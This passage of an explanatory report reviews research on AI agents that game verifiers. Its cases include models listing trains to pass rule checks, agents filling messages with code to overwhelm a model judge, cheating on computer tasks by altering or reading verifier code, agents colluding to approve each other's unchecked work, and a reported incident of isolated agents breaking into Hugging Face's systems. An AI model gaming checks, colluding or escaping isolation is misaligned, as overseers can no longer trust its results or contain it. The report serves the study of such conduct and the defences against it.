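Agents must not collude. In the example with three agents, suppose A believes 0.80 and pays 0.70 to take a place ahead of C. If C lowers its report from 0.70 to 0.40, A pays only 0.40. C loses 0.09 on its accuracy score, A saves 0.30, and they can share the 0.21 difference.

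The payments must also matter to the agents. Cassini's instrument teams cared about mass and money because they could use both. Credits are useless to a language model unless its instructions or training tie them to its goal. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the payoffs were part of the task, and the models responded to them. A model trained mainly to win work might accept losing credits in order to be chosen.

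Zhou and colleagues fix each agent's work before it reports, so an agent can manipulate only its stated confidence. Outside such a test, an agent could also shape the work to suit the auditor. If it can make irrelevant documents look relevant, it can honestly report that they will probably pass the audit and collect the full payment.

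## Checkers as targets: AI agents that pass tests without doing the task

An agent that knows how a verifier works can tailor its output to it. This matters most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer a language model gives during training and returns a reward. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including answers that pass the check without meeting its purpose.

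### Learning a rule, or listing the trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and features of their cars, such as colour, and states whether each train goes east or west. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

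A correct rule can take many forms, so the verifier can't compare the answer with a stored solution. It applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every direction is correct, but not that the answer is a general rule. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" passes, although it can't predict the direction of a third train.

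Some models gave answers of this kind. GPT-5 mini listed the eastbound trains one by one. GPT-5 once wrote a list that looked like a rule: a train goes east if it has any of several cars identified by name. Helff and colleagues suspect that training favours making lists look like rules. But a plain list passes the same check, so GPT-5 may only have been following the instruction to write a rule.

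To detect these shortcuts, they renamed every train and car, left the colours and other properties unchanged, and applied the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. The test needs only the final answer, so it works on models whose reasoning is private.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 solved with a real rule | Hardest 250 passed with a shortcut |
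|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 74% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 nano would seem to have solved about 77 percent of the hardest puzzles under the original check, but it actually solved 3 percent. More reasoning effort led GPT-5 mini to take more shortcuts but also raised the share of the hardest puzzles it actually solved from 8 to 44 percent.

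Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training with verifiable rewards, because eight models that apparently lacked such training took no shortcuts. Two OLMo models are exceptions, since they had this training and took none either. But OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training than OLMo-3, took some.

Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of a smaller OLMo model, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with renamed trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored about the same on both checks. Then its scores diverged, and by step 500 it was earning about 3.5 points more on the original check, out of a maximum of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. This was a single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in which check gave the reward.

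An agent could also pass the renaming test without doing the task. Renaming leaves the trains' properties unchanged, so an answer that identified each train by a full description of its cars would still pass, even if it were useless for new trains. Testing the answer on new trains would probably expose the problem.

### Paying for three load cases out of ten

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in 1991 for employees with several duties. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their theory to AI and summarizes their result as agents distorting their effort toward measurable tasks.

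Suppose a wing must withstand ten load cases, but the verifier's stress test covers only three. A structures agent has 20 hours for analysis and divides them in proportion to how much each case matters to it. Without a reward, all ten cases matter equally, so each gets 2 hours. If the coordinator rewards good test results, and this makes each tested case matter 11 times as much as an untested one, each tested case gets 5.5 hours and each untested case gets half an hour. If a stronger reward makes the tested cases matter 31 times as much, each untested case gets only 12 minutes. The test results improve, but the wing becomes more likely to fail in an untested case.

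The harm depends on how the tasks are related. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Tasks that draw on the same fixed budget of hours are substitutes. But if most of the work is building a computer model of the wing that serves all ten cases, a reward for three could also improve the other seven. When the tasks are substitutes, the coordinator should either test more cases or keep the reward weak.

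### Generous verifiers

Usually nobody can measure how far a verifier's score is from the true quality of the work. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can calculate both the score and the true quality. A small language model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by citing some of ten facts, such as the user's role. The policy is a program with 124,416 possible inputs, so another program can work out exactly which facts mattered. The true score is highest when the model cites those facts and no others.

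One imperfect verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. An explanation that cites three sufficient facts and five irrelevant ones gets full marks from this verifier, but its true score is only about 0.55 out of 1. After training against this verifier, the model scored 0.94 by the verifier's measure, but its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67 and it cited more facts than before.

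The table compares this verifier with three others. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. Where the table lists two true scores, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier rewarded | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
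| Citing exactly the right facts | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Citing enough facts to settle the decision | 21% | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Stating the right decision | 50% | 0.71 |
| Citing the right facts under a policy with one rule missing | 2 to 4% | 0.88 and 0.84 |

The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The verifier with the missing rule often gave the wrong score, but it did little harm because it still ranked most explanations correctly. At the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that scored too generously did more harm than those that scored too harshly.

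In ten further runs with different software and settings, the verifier that rewarded citing enough facts again produced worse explanations than exact scoring. The gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.2 originally, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller. An audit before training therefore seems useful for spotting a dangerous verifier, but not for predicting how much damage it will do.

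### Overwhelming a model-based judge

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a language model as part of the verifier, and it did no measurable harm. But the model only identified which facts an explanation cited, while a program did the scoring, and a judge with more discretion is easier to exploit.

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smartphone on which agents carry out tasks such as answering questions about a user's contacts. To verify the work, a program checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text. An agent trained against an early version of this verifier learned to exploit the search tasks, where the verifier checks only the final message to the user. The agent filled that message with increasingly complex code that contained no useful information. The code overwhelmed the language model, which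 accepted the answers. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a task-independent check on the message's style.

In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, about 99 percent of those the finished verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent for a language model that judged everything at once. However, these attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, whereas the earlier weakness appeared only when an agent trained against the verifier.

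### Weak tests that did little harm

A model trained on a flawed test doesn't always learn to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 programming tasks. One was rewarded based on about three tests per task, and the other on about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

The smaller test sets rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger ones rejected, and Zhang found that about 48 percent of these were definitely wrong. But after 400 training steps, the model trained on the smaller sets scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks. Wrong programs passed about as often at the start of training as at the end, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. So it seems to have made ordinary mistakes that the tests missed.

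The train puzzles may have been more harmful because one trick works on all of them, so every success reinforces the same habit, whereas each of Zhang's wrong programs is a separate mistake on a particular task. Zhang also used small models and short training runs, and makes no claim about larger models.

### Moving the checker out of reach

Some verifiers run in the same workspace as the agent they check, so the agent can alter the test or the software the test relies on. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three advanced models to look for ways to pass 1,860 computer tasks without doing them. The models couldn't see the verifiers' code, but they found a way to cheat on 409 tasks, or 22 percent.

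Zeng and colleagues then tested two defences. The first copies only the required output into a separate workspace, where the verifier runs and the agent can't interfere. In the second, one agent reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to cheat, and another repairs any weakness the first finds. This repeats up to 15 times. The repaired verifier must still accept known honest solutions, and a new agent must be able to solve the task honestly.

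The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The repairs used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model.

| Type of attempt | Original | Separate workspace | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with published tricks as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating with the verifier's code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
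| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

A separate workspace prevents tampering but hardly helps when an agent can read the verifier's code and tailor its output to the gaps. Repairing the verifier helps more in that case, although cheating still succeeds most of the time. Repeating the cycle of attack and repair is important because each repair can leave or create another weakness. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and repaired the verifier only once, under similar safeguards, agents that could read the code still cheated successfully 83 percent of the time.

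The safeguards matter because a verifier can reduce cheating by rejecting good work along with bad. Without the safeguards, the same figure fell to 57.5 percent, but the success rate for honest work dropped to 71 percent.

Isolation can also fail. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents used a software repository as a shared message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that they were trying to make the scoring program pass tasks that had no solution.

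### Tests the worker can't predict

Another defence is to keep the worker from knowing which tests it will face. Suppose the coordinator picks three of the wing's ten load cases at random after the structures agent has finished. An agent that prepared for only three cases has a 1 in 120 chance of facing those three. But an agent that skipped a single case still passes 70 percent of the time, so the penalty for failing must be much larger than what the agent gains by skipping it. The coordinator also needs to draw new cases each time, because an agent that trains repeatedly against the same three could learn to pass them, even if it never sees the list.

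Random selection only helps with cases on the coordinator's list. It won't reveal an eleventh load case that nobody thought of.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems, ranks formal proof checkers as the strongest kind of verifier, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. A model's opinion of its own work is near the bottom. The survey cites a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its correct results from flawed ones. Real experiments can reveal problems that no one anticipated, but they also need a reliable way to interpret the result. A robotic laboratory reported making dozens of new compounds, and later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them.

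Test results are also unreliable if an agent can interfere with the code that produces them. Zeng and colleagues tested graphics-chip programs, which had to be correct and fast. Opus 5 initially cheated successfully without hints in 93 percent of attempts. Moving the checks to a separate workspace and the timing outside the submitted program's control reduced this to 3 percent. When Opus 5 could see the verifier's code, though, it still cheated successfully in 81 percent of attempts after repeated repairs.

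An exact verifier checked the routing agents in an earlier section by simulating every route. No such verifier exists for a wing, because even a physical load test only shows how the wing behaves under the loads engineers apply.

### Training a worker against a checker

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which draws on work with Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that any fixed verifier eventually stops providing useful guidance as the agent improves. The verifier therefore has to improve too, for example by being trained alongside the agent.

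*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave two separate models, a coder and a tester, opposing rewards. The coder's reward was higher when its programs passed the tester's tests. The tester's reward was higher when its tests were valid and when the coder's programs failed them. A correct reference program supplied the right answer for each test, so the tester couldn't raise its reward by writing tests that expected wrong answers.

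Both models improved. In the medium-sized version, the coder's average score on three benchmarks rose from 60.8 to 66.2, slightly above the 65.1 it reached when trained on human-written tests. The tester's score, which combines the accuracy of its tests with the share of planted bugs they catch, rose from 8.9 to 15.3.

Separating the roles helped only modestly. A single model trained in both roles reached 64.7 as a coder and 15.1 as a tester. Wang and colleagues didn't let that model see the program when writing tests, because they expected it to write easy tests for its own code. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much collusion the separation prevented. Reading the code does help an independent tester. In the smallest version, hiding the code from the tester lowered the coder's score on one benchmark from 72.7 to 68.7.

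The balance of the tester's rewards also mattered. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only validity, the tester wrote trivial tests, and when they rewarded only difficulty, training became unstable. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that rewarding tests just because correct programs pass them encourages tests that almost any program can pass. Its method therefore also rewards tests for catching wrong programs, and uses trusted tests to decide which programs are wrong. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) also ties the tester's reward to ground truth, by measuring how much a test's results reveal about the true quality of the programs.

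Checking a model's scores against the truth doesn't always prevent gaming. *V1* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and score its own solutions, and rewards scores that match the correct result. According to the paper, the model may give every solution a safe middle score, or it may start producing empty solutions because they are easy to recognize as wrong.

All these methods rely on reference programs or trusted tests. A wing project has no correct wing to compare with, so a checker would need other evidence. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes that agents with the same model and information can make the same mistakes, but that even a checker using the same model as the worker can add new evidence by consulting an independent source.

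### Agents that approve each other's work

Collusion appears more clearly when two agents check each other. Luo and colleagues studied a game, designed by Shi and others, in which each agent completes a task and then accepts or rejects its partner's work. An agent may accept only after reading its partner's full work log, but the log is too long to send, so the agents should always reject.

The reward encourages checkers to accept work without checking it. A checker earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the work was correct. Because the agents solve about 87 percent of their tasks, accepting without evidence earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting earns 1.3. In the original experiments, pairs from ten models began approving each other's unchecked work in 93.6 percent of runs. More capable workers make the problem worse, because accepting blindly is then right more often.

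Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model with rewards based on the evidence instead. An agent that had the full log gained 1 point for a right verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it lost 1 point for accepting and got nothing for rejecting. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65 to 1 percent, while success on their own tasks hardly changed, going from 87 to 86.5 percent. When the full log could be sent and did arrive, the trained agents accepted about as often as before, so they hadn't simply learned to reject everything.

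Changing the reward may not stop agents from approving each other's unchecked work once they have formed the habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) told pairs of agents that rewards had stopped, but the agents still approved each other's unchecked work in 56 to 100 percent of rounds, depending on the model. Replacing one agent with a newcomer weakened the other's habit in two of the three models, but didn't end it in any of them. Without rewards, the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts.

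Cahyono lifted the message limit so that agents could send the log, which had been too long. Shortening the log would also have solved the problem. Agents that had been approving each other's work blindly immediately began to use the logs, and accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work.
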